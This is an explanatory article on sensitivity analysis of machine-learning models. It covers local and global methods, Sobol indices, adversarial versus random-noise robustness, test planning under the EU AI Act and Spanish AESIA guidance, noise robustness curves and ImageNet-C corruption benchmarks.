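# Sensitivity analysis of machine-learning models: noise, distribution shift, adversarial perturbation and Sobol indices

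## What sensitivity analysis of a trained model measures

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how changes in what goes into a model affect its output. Hydrologists, engineers and economists use it on simulations of rivers, structures and markets, and machine-learning practitioners use it on models fitted to data, such as image classifiers, credit scores and language models. Anything the analyst varies is called a factor, and a deliberate change to a factor is called a perturbation. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, count parameters, initial conditions, structural choices and assumptions as factors. For a machine-learning model, factors range from the brightness of one pixel to the learning rate.

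Many authors confuse sensitivity analysis with the closely related uncertainty analysis. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) define uncertainty analysis as measuring how uncertain a prediction is, and sensitivity analysis as finding which uncertain inputs are responsible.

### The model as one link in a chain

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values or the fields of a loan application, and returns a score f(x), such as a price or a probability. Training is also a function, which returns the model f. Its inputs are a data set, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and a random seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing the data, the hyperparameters or the seed can produce a different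 f.

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, represent the whole process as a chain of such functions. An analyst can perturb the inputs to any function in the chain and measure the effect on its output.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out | A sensitivity question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuner | data, learner, range of hyperparameters to search, loss, performance measure | chosen hyperparameters | Would another performance measure have led to another learning rate? |
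| Learner | training data, hyperparameters | trained model | How far do predictions move if 5% of the training rows go missing? |
| Performance measure | test data, trained model | estimated error | How much does the error rise on blurred images? |
| Explanation method | trained model, settings of the method, data for querying the model | explanation | Does the ranking of features depend on the method's settings? |

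They also define a function that maps hyperparameters directly to the estimated error. Studying it takes a lot of compute because every evaluation requires a training run. Their learner does not take the random seed as an input, but it should, because two runs that differ only in the seed can produce different models.

Changing the hyperparameters changes the trained model, which in turn changes its explanations, even when the data used to compute them stay the same. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that this may look obvious. It matters in practice because a feature ranking computed from one trained model inherits the sensitivity of the training run, and the ranking doesn't show how large that sensitivity was.

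### Local and global analysis

A function small enough to analyse by hand shows how a reasonable-looking test can miss a factor. Let

g(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x3,

where the inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Treat g as the trained model and x1, x2 and x3 as its features. The partial derivatives, meaning the rate at which the output changes when one input moves and the others stay put, are

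∂g/∂x1 = 1 + x3, ∂g/∂x2 = 2, ∂g/∂x3 = x1.

At the origin, where every feature is at its average, they equal 1, 2 and 0. An analyst who looked only at this point would rank x2 first and x1 second, and would drop x3 from the study.

Larger steps from the origin do not reveal the effect of x3 either, because g is zero for every value of x3 when x1 and x2 are zero. From (2, 0, 0), a unit step in x3 adds 2 to the output, as much as a unit step in x2 does. From (−2, 0, 0), the same step subtracts 2. About 32% of inputs have an x1 beyond ±1, and for all of them the derivative with respect to x3 is larger in size than the derivative with respect to x1 at the origin, which is 1. The effect of x3 is missed at the origin because it comes from the product term. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1, raising x3 from 0 to 1 adds nothing, and raising both adds 2. The extra 1 comes from an interaction, which is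 a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Moving one factor at a time from a single baseline cannot detect interactions.

This is the weakness of local analysis, which varies factors around one point. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulations, notes that local indices depend entirely on the choice of that point. In g, shifting the baseline by one standard deviation, to (0, 0, −1), changes the derivatives to 0, 2 and 0, so x1 now also appears to have no effect. The same paper points out that a near-zero derivative cannot distinguish a minimum from an inflection point. In g, the derivative is zero because the baseline has switched the interaction off, not because of a minimum or an inflection point.

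The baseline matters in machine learning because practitioners routinely standardise features to mean zero, and every product term disappears at the natural baseline, where all features are zero. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) uses a similar test function, X1² + X2·X3 + X4, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the midpoint of those ranges, the function's derivatives with respect to X2 and X3 are both 0.5, so a one-at-a-time test detects both inputs but doesn't show that they interact.

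Global analysis varies the factors together over their whole range and treats them as random variables with stated distributions. Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric argument for it. If the possible inputs form a cube, changing one factor at a time from the centre can reach the faces but never the corners, so every test point lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube's volume with three factors and 0.25% with ten. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, repeats the calculation and calls the ratio a very generous upper bound, because the test points form only a thin cross inside the sphere. With ten factors, the smallest convex shape that contains the cross fills one part in 3.6 million of the cube.

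This matters only for nonlinear models, since a linear function has the same derivatives everywhere, but few models are linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and could confirm a linear model in only 7 or 8% of them, while 61% had a clearly nonlinear one. Yet between 34% and 42% of the analyses, depending on how one counts the unclear cases, varied only one factor at a time. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), most non-specialists still take "sensitivity analysis" to mean varying one factor at a time.

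Analysts have reasons to vary one factor at a time around a baseline. If only one factor changed, that factor caused the change in the output, and the model is less likely to crash near a familiar baseline. For a neural network, one backward pass also gives the derivatives of a score with respect to every input. Sometimes the question itself is local. For example, an average over all applicants doesn't tell a bank customer what would have changed the decision on her application. But it is a mistake to report a local result as a statement about the model in general.

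Global sensitivity results also depend on the method, because there are many ways to summarise sensitivity over a whole range of inputs. The average of ∂g/∂x3 over the input distribution is still zero, since positive and negative values of x1 cancel, but the averages of the squared derivatives are 2 for x1, 4 for x2 and 1 for x3. Razavi and colleagues warn that different methods can give conflicting results on the same problem, and they want analysts to decide the purpose of a study before choosing a method.

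### Average case and worst case

Suppose that each input of g may move by at most 0.1 from the origin. If the moves are random and evenly spread over that interval, the output changes by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the moves are chosen to be as harmful as possible, all three inputs rise by 0.1 and the output changes by 0.31. The first result describes the effect of typical perturbations (the average case), and the second describes the effect of the most harmful perturbation within the limit (the worst case). Finding the worst case takes a search, and the result of such a search is an adversarial perturbation.

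The gap between the worst change and a random one is small with three inputs and widens as inputs are added. For a linear score that weights d inputs equally, the worst change is √(3d) times the standard deviation of a random one. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, have 3,072 pixel values, so the ratio is 96. Neural networks are not linear, but this arithmetic makes their test results less surprising.

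*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both average-case and worst-case sensitivity on a ResNet-18, a common image network, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. In the average case, under random perturbations of radius 0.03, the prediction stayed correct with a probability of 97.64%. In the worst case, under AutoAttack, a suite of search procedures, accuracy was 0.0%. The first figure covers only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation, while the second covers the whole test set, but the second would be zero on either set of images. The gap between the figures also depends on the attack's budget, so it is not a fixed property of the network.

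Training on random noise raised the average-case figure to 99.12% but left accuracy under the strongest attacks near zero. Training on worst-case perturbations raised the average-case figure to 99.63% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.34%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.85% to 83.83%. This asymmetry is partly a matter of logic, because if no perturbation within a limit changes the prediction, no random one within that limit does either. But a thousand random perturbations can all be harmless even when a harmful one exists within the same limit.

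*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops an intermediate criterion, robustness to most perturbations, on the view that the average case is too brittle and the worst case too conservative. Zhang and colleagues report a similar measure. For the ordinarily trained network, 89.82% of correctly classified images kept their label under at least 99% of random perturbations of radius 0.03. This is well below the average of 97.64%, which can hide a minority of images close to a decision boundary.

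### Sensitivity of a prediction and of a performance measure

The analyst also has to choose which output to analyze. Razavi and colleagues note that it can be the model's response or a measure of how well that response fits observed data. For an image classifier, the choice is between the score for one image and the accuracy over a test set.

Measuring the change in error instead of the change in predictions can reverse a conclusion about whether an input matters. Permutation importance, a common way to rank features, shuffles one column of the test set among its rows and records the rise in error. Shuffling x3 in a large test set for g changes each prediction by x1 times the change in x3, and the mean squared change in prediction is 2. If the true target is g itself, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, and x3 looks important. If the true target is x1 + 2·x2, the model learned the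 product term by mistake, and the error is 1 both before and after the shuffle. Permutation importance then gives x3 a score of zero, although the predictions changed just as much as in the first case.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a perturbation changes many predictions. If a perturbation turns 50 right answers in 1,000 into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is unchanged, but a tenth of the predictions are different. A model's scores can also change substantially without changing any predictions, if no input's score crosses a decision threshold.

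*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies neural networks to a problem in topology, makes the same distinction and adds that features with high local sensitivity often differ from those the model needs for correct answers. The classification of individual methods is less settled. That paper classifies SHAP, which splits a single prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, as a measure of contribution to predictive performance, while *Rule of Thumb* (2026) classifies it as a measure of sensitivity. The second classification is better because SHAP, in its usual form, divides up the model's output without using the true labels.

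*Rule of Thumb* also uses the term "sensitivity analysis" only for effects on the output. It treats tests of predictiveness as a separate family, similar to ablation studies, in which researchers remove a component and measure how much performance drops. Scholbeck and colleagues call both sensitivity analysis. Their usage is easier to defend, since an error rate is also the output of a function, but it requires authors to say which output they mean.

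### Origins, and a second discovery

Razavi and colleagues trace the field to the design of experiments, a set of early twentieth-century statistical methods for learning about several variables from a few costly, noisy trials. In the 1970s and 1980s, the setting changed with the use of computer simulations. A simulation usually has no noise, so running it twice with the same inputs gives the same output. The analyst can also choose the inputs freely.

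The central piece of mathematics is older than that. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding showed how to write a function of independent variables as a constant, plus terms in one variable each, plus terms in pairs, and so on upwards. The example g already has this form, with the terms x1, 2·x2 and x1·x3 and no term in x3 alone. In 1990 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' used the decomposition to divide the variance of a model's output among such terms, and the shares now bear his name as Sobol indices. (Some histories give 1993, the year of the English version.)

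Machine learning researchers developed much of this independently. Scholbeck and colleagues describe partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, as a redevelopment of the same approach. A partial dependence plot fixes one feature at a value, averages the model's output over all the others, and repeats this along the feature's range. For x3 in g, the plot is a flat line at zero, so it is another global summary that misses the interaction. Scholbeck and colleagues make a similar complaint about ablation analysis of hyperparameters, which changes settings step by step and closely resembles the one-at-a-time methods that sensitivity analysts had criticised for years.

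Different names made the overlap harder to notice. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) lists functional ANOVA and high-dimensional model representation as other names for Hoeffding's decomposition, and shows that the Fourier analysis computer scientists apply to functions of bits is a special case of it. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the inputs are independent, splitting each term of the decomposition equally among its features gives the SHAP values. For g at (2, 0, 1), the product term equals 2, so it adds 1 each to the SHAP values of x1 and x3.

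Researchers in the two fields now read each other's work. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a machine-learning paper, credits the decomposition to the literature on sensitivity analysis. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) applies a machine-learning tool to engineering, using curves that show how one prediction changes as one feature varies.

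### How far the claim reaches

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. They make this case partly to give credit to earlier work and partly for practical reasons. Sensitivity analysts have established workflows, such as screening many factors with a method that needs little computation before applying more demanding methods to the few that matter. They also define what "important" means before they measure it. In machine learning, the definition often depends on the method, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared. Even counterfactual explanations fit the framework, as sensitivity analysis in reverse. They start from a desired prediction and look for the smallest change to the input that would produce it.

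They do not claim that it covers every possible interpretation, and they leave out unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, arguing that interpretability research has mostly ignored it. Dependent features are a harder problem, because varying one feature while its correlated partner stays fixed produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and Hoeffding's decomposition may no longer be unique.

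A sensitivity describes how the model responds to an input, and it applies to the world only under further assumptions about what causes what. For example, a model that predicts illness from the number of pills in a patient's cabinet may respond strongly to that number, but throwing the pills away would lower the prediction without improving the patient's health.

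## Planning the analysis: what to vary, how far, and what to record

Before the first run, the analyst should choose and write down the question, the factors to vary, the range for each factor, the output to record, the number of runs and the pass mark. Each choice can change the result, and it is easy to bias a choice made after seeing the results towards the answer somebody wanted.

### The question

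Four questions cover most sensitivity tests, and they need different evidence.

| Question | Usual name | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors matter most? | factor prioritisation | each factor's share of the output variance |
| Which factors can the analyst ignore? | factor fixing | evidence that a factor has little effect, alone or in combination |
| Where does the model fail? | factor mapping | a description of the failing inputs, such as dark images with small objects |
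| How bad can the output get? | worst-case analysis | a limit on the change within a stated perturbation budget ε |

Ranking factors is a different task from deciding which ones to discard. For example, the function g(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x3 has variance 6 when its inputs are independent standard normals. Of this, x1 alone contributes 1, x2 contributes 4 and the product term contributes 1. A ranking by separate contributions puts x3 last because it contributes nothing by itself, but fixing x3 at zero removes the product term and a sixth of the variance.

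Random testing cannot establish a model's worst-case behavior. If 1,000 independent random perturbations cause no failures, the analyst can conclude only that the failure rate under the sampled distribution is probably below 0.3%.

### Factors and their ranges

The list of factors should include those the analyst holds fixed. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, compare methods on a ten-parameter model of how materials resist deformation. To keep the comparison simple, they fix the temperature, strain and strain rate at one combination. Their ranking of the ten parameters holds for that combination and might differ at a higher temperature. Similarly, the results of testing an image classifier on pictures from a single camera might not hold for another camera.

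Each factor that varies needs a range and, for a global analysis, a probability distribution over that range. These choices can determine the result. For example, if y = x1 + x2 and the inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, each accounts for 50% of the variance of y. Doubling the standard deviation of x1 to 2 raises its variance to 4 and its share to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, even though a unit step in either input still adds 1 to y.

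Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands of euros, as a constant plus 3 times the floor area in square metres minus the age in years. Across the houses on sale, the standard deviation is 30 square metres for area and 20 years for age. If the two are independent, area accounts for 95% of the variance in predicted price. If the question is instead about errors in the records, with standard deviations of 1 square metre and 10 years, area's share falls to 8%. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the analysis is meant to explain why predictions differ between houses or to find which field a data team should check.

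The centre of a range matters as well as its width. In g, moving the mean of x3 from 0 to 2 raises the average slope of x1 from 1 to 3. This raises the separate share of x1 from 17% to 64%, even though the distribution of x1 stays the same. The plan should therefore give a source for every range, such as operating logs or an instrument's specification. If two ranges are equally defensible, it is worth running both and reporting whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

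Analysts must also decide whether the factors can vary independently. Francom and Nachtsheim put this question immediately after the computing budget, because the answer can rule out some methods. Varying height and weight separately, for example, produces patients who could not exist.

Modellers can also choose a range to suit their interests. In 2013 Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, a checklist for models that inform policy, which extends the analysis from numerical inputs to the assumptions and motives behind a model. Under one rule, reviewers look for modellers who have understated the uncertainty in their inputs to make a result look precise, or exaggerated it to delay a decision. If a vendor tested a face-recognition system on brightness changes of 5% but the customer's outdoor cameras varied by 50%, an auditor would object to the range even if the vendor's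 calculation were flawless. Other rules concern unstated assumptions, openness, and whether the model addresses the right problem. Auditing produces no score and relies on the reviewer's judgement, so it can complement a numerical analysis but not replace it.

### The output to record

Many tests of classifiers record only whether the predicted label changed, which discards most of the information. In the table below, a model approves any applicant with a score of at least 0.5, and all three applicants should be approved. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score given to the correct answer, so larger values are worse.

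| Applicant | Score before | Score after | Label | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | stays "approve" | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.49 | changes to "reject" | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | stays "reject" | 1.20 | 3.00 |

A label-only test detects only the change for B, whose score hardly moved. It misses the 0.40 fall in A's score, which leaves A close to rejection, and the model's much greater confidence in its mistake about C. The change for B still matters, because it means a rejection for the applicant. Storing the raw score for every input, before and after the perturbation, is sensible because an analyst can later compute labels, accuracy and loss from scores and true answers, but cannot recover scores from labels.

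The results can also depend on the scale chosen for the score. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a price as x1 + x2, where the inputs are independent standard normals. On the log scale, each input accounts for half the variance and there is no interaction. On the price scale, the output is exp(x1 + x2), and each input alone accounts for 27% of the variance, while their interaction accounts for 46%. A classifier's results can likewise differ between probabilities and log-odds, the two usual scales for its score.

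Francom and Nachtsheim discuss an alternative that avoids this problem, the delta index. It measures how far the whole distribution of outputs shifts when one input is fixed, and it stays the same if the output is log-transformed. It is harder to interpret than a share of variance and can rank the inputs differently. In their materials example, the second-ranked input is input 3 under variance-based measures and input 7 under the delta index. If a plan doesn't name its measure, the analyst can pick whichever ranking looks better.

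### The number of runs and the pass mark

The number of runs an analyst can do depends on how long each one takes. A new prediction is usually quick, but changing a hyperparameter means retraining the model. If training takes six hours, 25 runs take just over six days on one machine, and 1,000 take 250 days.

A few dozen model runs can be enough to find the most influential input. Francom and Nachtsheim identified input 6 as the dominant one of ten with a 25-run screening design, in which several inputs change together in a fixed pattern. The Morris method, which repeats one-at-a-time changes from random starting points, gave the same dominant input after 44 runs. Estimating each input's share of the output variance precisely took about 1,000 runs, even with a surrogate.

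When the output is an accuracy, the number of test examples limits how small a drop the analyst can detect. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and blurring the images turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If the analyst compares each image with its own blurred version, the 95% interval for the drop is about 0.8 to 3.2 points. The interval is more than twice as wide, and includes zero, if the analyst treats the two accuracies as results from separate samples.

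If the pass mark allows a drop of at most 3 points, the estimate of 2 passes, but the interval extends beyond 3. The analyst has to state in advance whether the estimate or the whole interval must meet the limit, how severe the blur will be, and whether the limit applies to the average or to every group of users. For a safety-critical system, it is better to require the whole interval to lie within the limit, because otherwise a small, noisy test makes it easier for a bad model to pass.

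### Fixing the perturbations before the test

A perturbation protocol specifies the changes and their severities before anyone compares models. Cenacchi (2026), in *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction*, a paper on making neural networks use fewer internal features, used four kinds of perturbation at three levels each:

- hiding 10%, 30% or 50% of the features at random
- adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of each feature's own
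- rounding values to 8, 6 or 4 bits
- removing contiguous blocks that make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the input

All methods used the same test conditions and random seeds. Cenacchi applied the perturbations only at evaluation and did no extra tuning for robustness, so no method could benefit from earlier exposure to them.

The protocol has gaps too. It allows the perturbation to act on either the raw input or the network's internal representation and treats the two as equivalent, although the layers in between can amplify or suppress noise. It also averages performance over all twelve conditions, which can hide a failure that would matter in deployment. A model with 90% accuracy in eleven conditions and 30% in the twelfth has the same 85% average as a model with 85% accuracy in every condition.

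If a model is tuned on the test perturbations, the test no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar changes. This happens when the model is trained on the same blur filter that the test uses and, less obviously, when the test results are used to choose between models. Suppose a team measures the accuracy of 20 equally robust models under blur, each with a standard error of about 1 point. If the measurement errors are independent, the best-scoring model will on average appear nearly 2 points better than it is. The bias is smaller, but still present, when the models make some of the same mistakes.

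Training on expected corruptions is still reasonable. A factory that knows how its camera blurs should train on images with that blur. It should also keep some images and some kinds of corruption out of development, and report results on familiar and unfamiliar corruptions separately.

### What the official rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist deliberate manipulation, including adversarial examples. Average-case tests are mostly relevant to the requirement on errors, and worst-case tests to the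 one on manipulation. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no numerical pass mark, severity or perturbation budget, so providers have to justify their own.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as recruitment, and the later date to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

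The most detailed official advice on testing comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. In Guide 10, on robustness, AESIA (2025) recommends six steps: set requirements and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results against the metrics, interpret the results, and decide. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Omnibus.

If a system misses its goal, AESIA tells the provider to return to an earlier step and repeat until the system meets it. The provider may improve the model, but may also add metrics, rethink the experiments or correct the analysis. Repeating the process on the same test set risks passing a model that should fail. If such a model has a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. A provider should use fresh test data and perturbations after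 each failure, and disclose the number of attempts.

The guide's worked example is a system that flags false police reports. Testers take equal numbers of true and false reports and randomly change 5% of the words (ten in a 200-word report), using a general Spanish vocabulary, to see whether the classification holds. The example specifies how many words to change but not how many variants to make, which output to compare or how much that output may change. It also includes no check that a changed report still deserves its original label, although replacing "not" or "stolen" could alter the facts.

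AESIA wants providers to verify both local and global robustness. In its local example, a classifier must still recognise a picture of a car after a 5-degree rotation. A guarantee for that picture does not cover other pictures, and a global guarantee requires a valid range for every input feature. AESIA's guide defines "sensitivity" as how far the output is *allowed* to vary, as with the permitted dose from an insulin pump, whereas sensitivity analysts use the word for the variation they measure. Many of the guide's robustness metrics, such as the F1 score and root mean squared error, are ordinary performance metrics that indicate robustness only when testers compare them across conditions.

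Guide 9, on accuracy, is stricter about tuning. AESIA (2025) tells providers not to use any information from the test set when they adjust hyperparameters. It suggests nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the hyperparameters and an outer loop measures accuracy on data the inner loop never used. The same rule should cover test perturbations. The guide also quotes the Act's Annex IV, which requires technical documentation to include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

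Both guides draw on international standards. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural-network robustness, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives background on existing assessment methods. According to the Spanish trade news site Casadomo (2023), Part 2 concentrates on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for a whole set of inputs. Formal methods suit worst-case questions, but AESIA notes that those that scale to large networks rely on approximations and may fail to prove a true property. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the model fails. Formal methods also need a mathematical description of the perturbation with a bounded parameter, so the proof depends on the range someone chooses.

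### What a report must state

Another team can repeat an analysis only if the report states:

- the question, and the decision that depends on the answer
- the model version, preprocessing, software, hardware and numerical precision
- the test examples, how the team selected them, and any overlap with data used for training or tuning
- the factors varied, and the values of those held fixed
- the range or distribution of each factor, its units, its source, and any dependence between factors
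- the code for each perturbation, the point in the system where it acts, and the evidence that the correct answer stays the same
- the output and its scale, with the decision threshold and the reason for it
- the number of runs, the random seeds, and any runs that crashed or that the team excluded
- the sensitivity measure and the method for calculating its uncertainty
- the pass mark, the date on which the team set it, and any later change
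- the perturbations used in training or model selection, and the number of earlier attempts at the test
- the results for every condition and relevant group, alongside any average

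## Adding random noise and corruption to inputs

The simplest average-case test adds random noise to an input and measures how much the score moves. It suits errors that nobody chooses, such as a misread thermometer, a wrongly recorded age or a wet camera lens. (Typing errors play the same role for text prompts.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a noise model that matches the known measurement error, such as an instrument's stated accuracy.
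2. Set the size of the noise separately for each feature, in that feature's own units.
3. Draw fresh noise many times for each test input and run the model on every noisy copy.
4. Record the standard deviation of the scores and the share of copies whose label differs from the original.
5. Raise the noise level, repeat, and plot the results against it. This plot is a robustness curve.

### A worked example

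Take g(x) = x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x3 at the origin, where the score is 0, and suppose the decision changes if the score falls below −0.5. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each input gives the score a variance of σ² + 4σ² + σ⁴. For σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.0501, so the standard deviation is about 0.224.

| Noise σ | Standard deviation of the score | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | Share of draws that change the decision |
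|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 29% |

Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the spread of the scores but changes ten times as many decisions. Because the threshold is fixed, the wider spread puts it 1.1 standard deviations away instead of 2.2, and a normal distribution has far more of its mass beyond the nearer point. Doubling the noise again, to 0.4, only raises the share of changed decisions from 13% to 29%. The share cannot exceed 50%, because this noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. A test at σ = 0.05 alone would have given almost no indication of how many decisions change at 0.2.

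The result also depends on the input, so the procedure covers a whole test set. At (2, 0, 0) the model's output also depends on x3, and noise of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.30. With a threshold 0.5 below the score at that point, the noise would change about 5% of decisions instead of 1.3%.

Estimating how often noise causes a rare change takes many draws. If the true share is 1.3%, there is a 28% chance that 100 draws will include no changes. Estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes about 30,000 draws, whereas 200 are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the score that closely. Spreading the draws over many inputs is usually better than repeating them on a few, because extra draws on one applicant give no information about the others.

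### Noise, missing values and shuffled columns in tables

The house-price model from earlier predicts the price, in thousands of euros, as 3 times the area minus the age. If the records have errors of 1 square metre in area and 10 years in age, adding noise of the same size moves the predicted price by a standard deviation of 10.4 thousand euros. A common shortcut sets the noise to a fixed percentage of each feature's standard deviation. At 5%, the noise is 1.5 square metres and 1 year, and the predicted price moves by only 4.6 thousand euros because the noise in age is ten times too small. The shortcut is still reasonable when nobody knows how large the errors are.

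The standard deviation used in the shortcut should be computed on the training data. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the shortcut to test whether explanations stay stable under noise, but they computed the standard deviation on whichever split they were perturbing. They had split their data at random, so this probably made little difference, except perhaps on their smallest test set, which had 51 rows.

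The choice of which standard deviation to scale the noise by matters much more when the test data come from somewhere else. Suppose a blood measurement has a standard deviation of 10 in the training data but only 4 at one hospital. Noise of 10% of the hospital's standard deviation is then 0.4 units instead of 1. If the same thing happened to every feature of g, the noise would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and the 1.3% of changed decisions at the origin would drop to practically zero, so the model would look more robust at that hospital only because the noise was smaller.

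Some features should not receive Gaussian noise. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) do not add noise to categorical features such as gender, because changing the category alters the meaning of the record. They do add noise to whole-number features, but round the results.

To simulate missing values, Mikriukov and colleagues blank each entry with a set probability and fill the gap with a median computed from the perturbed data. A deployed model that scores one applicant at a time can't compute that median, so a fill value stored from training is more realistic. Random blanking also assumes that gaps are unrelated to the values. In practice, a doctor may skip a test because the patient looks healthy, and a model that handles random gaps well can do badly when gaps arise this way.

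They also shuffle the values in a fraction of the columns among the rows, as permutation importance does. This simulates measurement error poorly, because the new value typically differs from the old one by about 1.4 times the feature's standard deviation.

### A bound on the error under noise

Levene and Harris condense the procedure's results into one number, θ, for each noise level σ. They treat the network as a black box, using only its outputs. θ is the smallest value for which the error on the noisy test set is at most θ with a probability of at least 95%. An analyst can estimate it by adding noise to the whole test set, computing the error, repeating this many times and taking the 95th percentile of the errors. The error is the mean squared error for regression and the Brier score for classification. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the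 true answer, scaled so that the worst possible prediction scores 1.

The bound applies to the average over a test set, not to individual predictions. For g, with g itself as the true target, 1,000 random test inputs and noise of 0.1, the mean squared error averages 0.070 and the bound θ is about 0.076, but roughly 6% of individual predictions have a squared error above 0.25. The 95% is also an estimate from random draws, unlike the guarantees from methods that use noise to certify a prediction.

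Levene and Harris draw their robustness curves by dividing θ by the error without noise and plotting the ratio as σ rises from 0 to 1. At σ = 1, the noise is as large as the feature's own standard deviation. They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped growth curve, which matches all their curves closely. The function starts flat, rises steeply and then levels off. They call the point where the initial flat part bends upwards the knee.

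The study tested small networks on five data sets. Two are regression tasks with 31 data points and one input each, where error was measured on the training data. The others are medical records on heart disease, measurements of breast tumour cells, and 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The multiples at σ = 1 in the table are calculated from the study's fitted curves, with noise on every numeric feature.

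| Data set | σ at which the error doubles | Error at σ = 1, as a multiple of the error without noise | Robustness index (higher means more robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

The last column should not be used to choose a model. Levene and Harris built the index to compare the shapes of the curves, so they first rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in how much the error grows. The cancer-deaths network ranks as the most robust of the five, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level and ends up 94 times as large. The heart-disease network, whose error never doubles, ranks fourth.

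Dividing the error under noise by the error without noise also penalises accurate models. Without noise, the breast-cancer network has a Brier score of 0.020 and the heart-disease network has 0.106. At σ = 1 their scores are about 0.11 and 0.21, so the breast-cancer network still has the lower error, although its error has grown by a larger factor. A robustness curve should show the error itself, with the ratio alongside it.

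The knee also needs care as a tolerance limit, because the error there can already be well above the original. For cancer deaths it is 17.6 times the original, so Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point for the regression tasks and the knee only for the classification tasks. Even for MNIST, the error at the knee is 2.8 times the original. The plot must also show the share of features perturbed, because this affects how much noise the model tolerates. When each MNIST pixel has only a 25% chance of receiving noise, the error doubles at σ = 0.46 instead of 0.15.

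### Corrupting images: ImageNet-C

Independent noise on each pixel is a poor model of rain or a shaking camera, which change many pixels together. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard corruption test. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

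Some corruptions are harder than others, so for each one Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a model's error rates at the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

ResNet-50, a later network, had a lower mCE than AlexNet, at 76.7%, because it made fewer mistakes in general. Its error on clean images was also much lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

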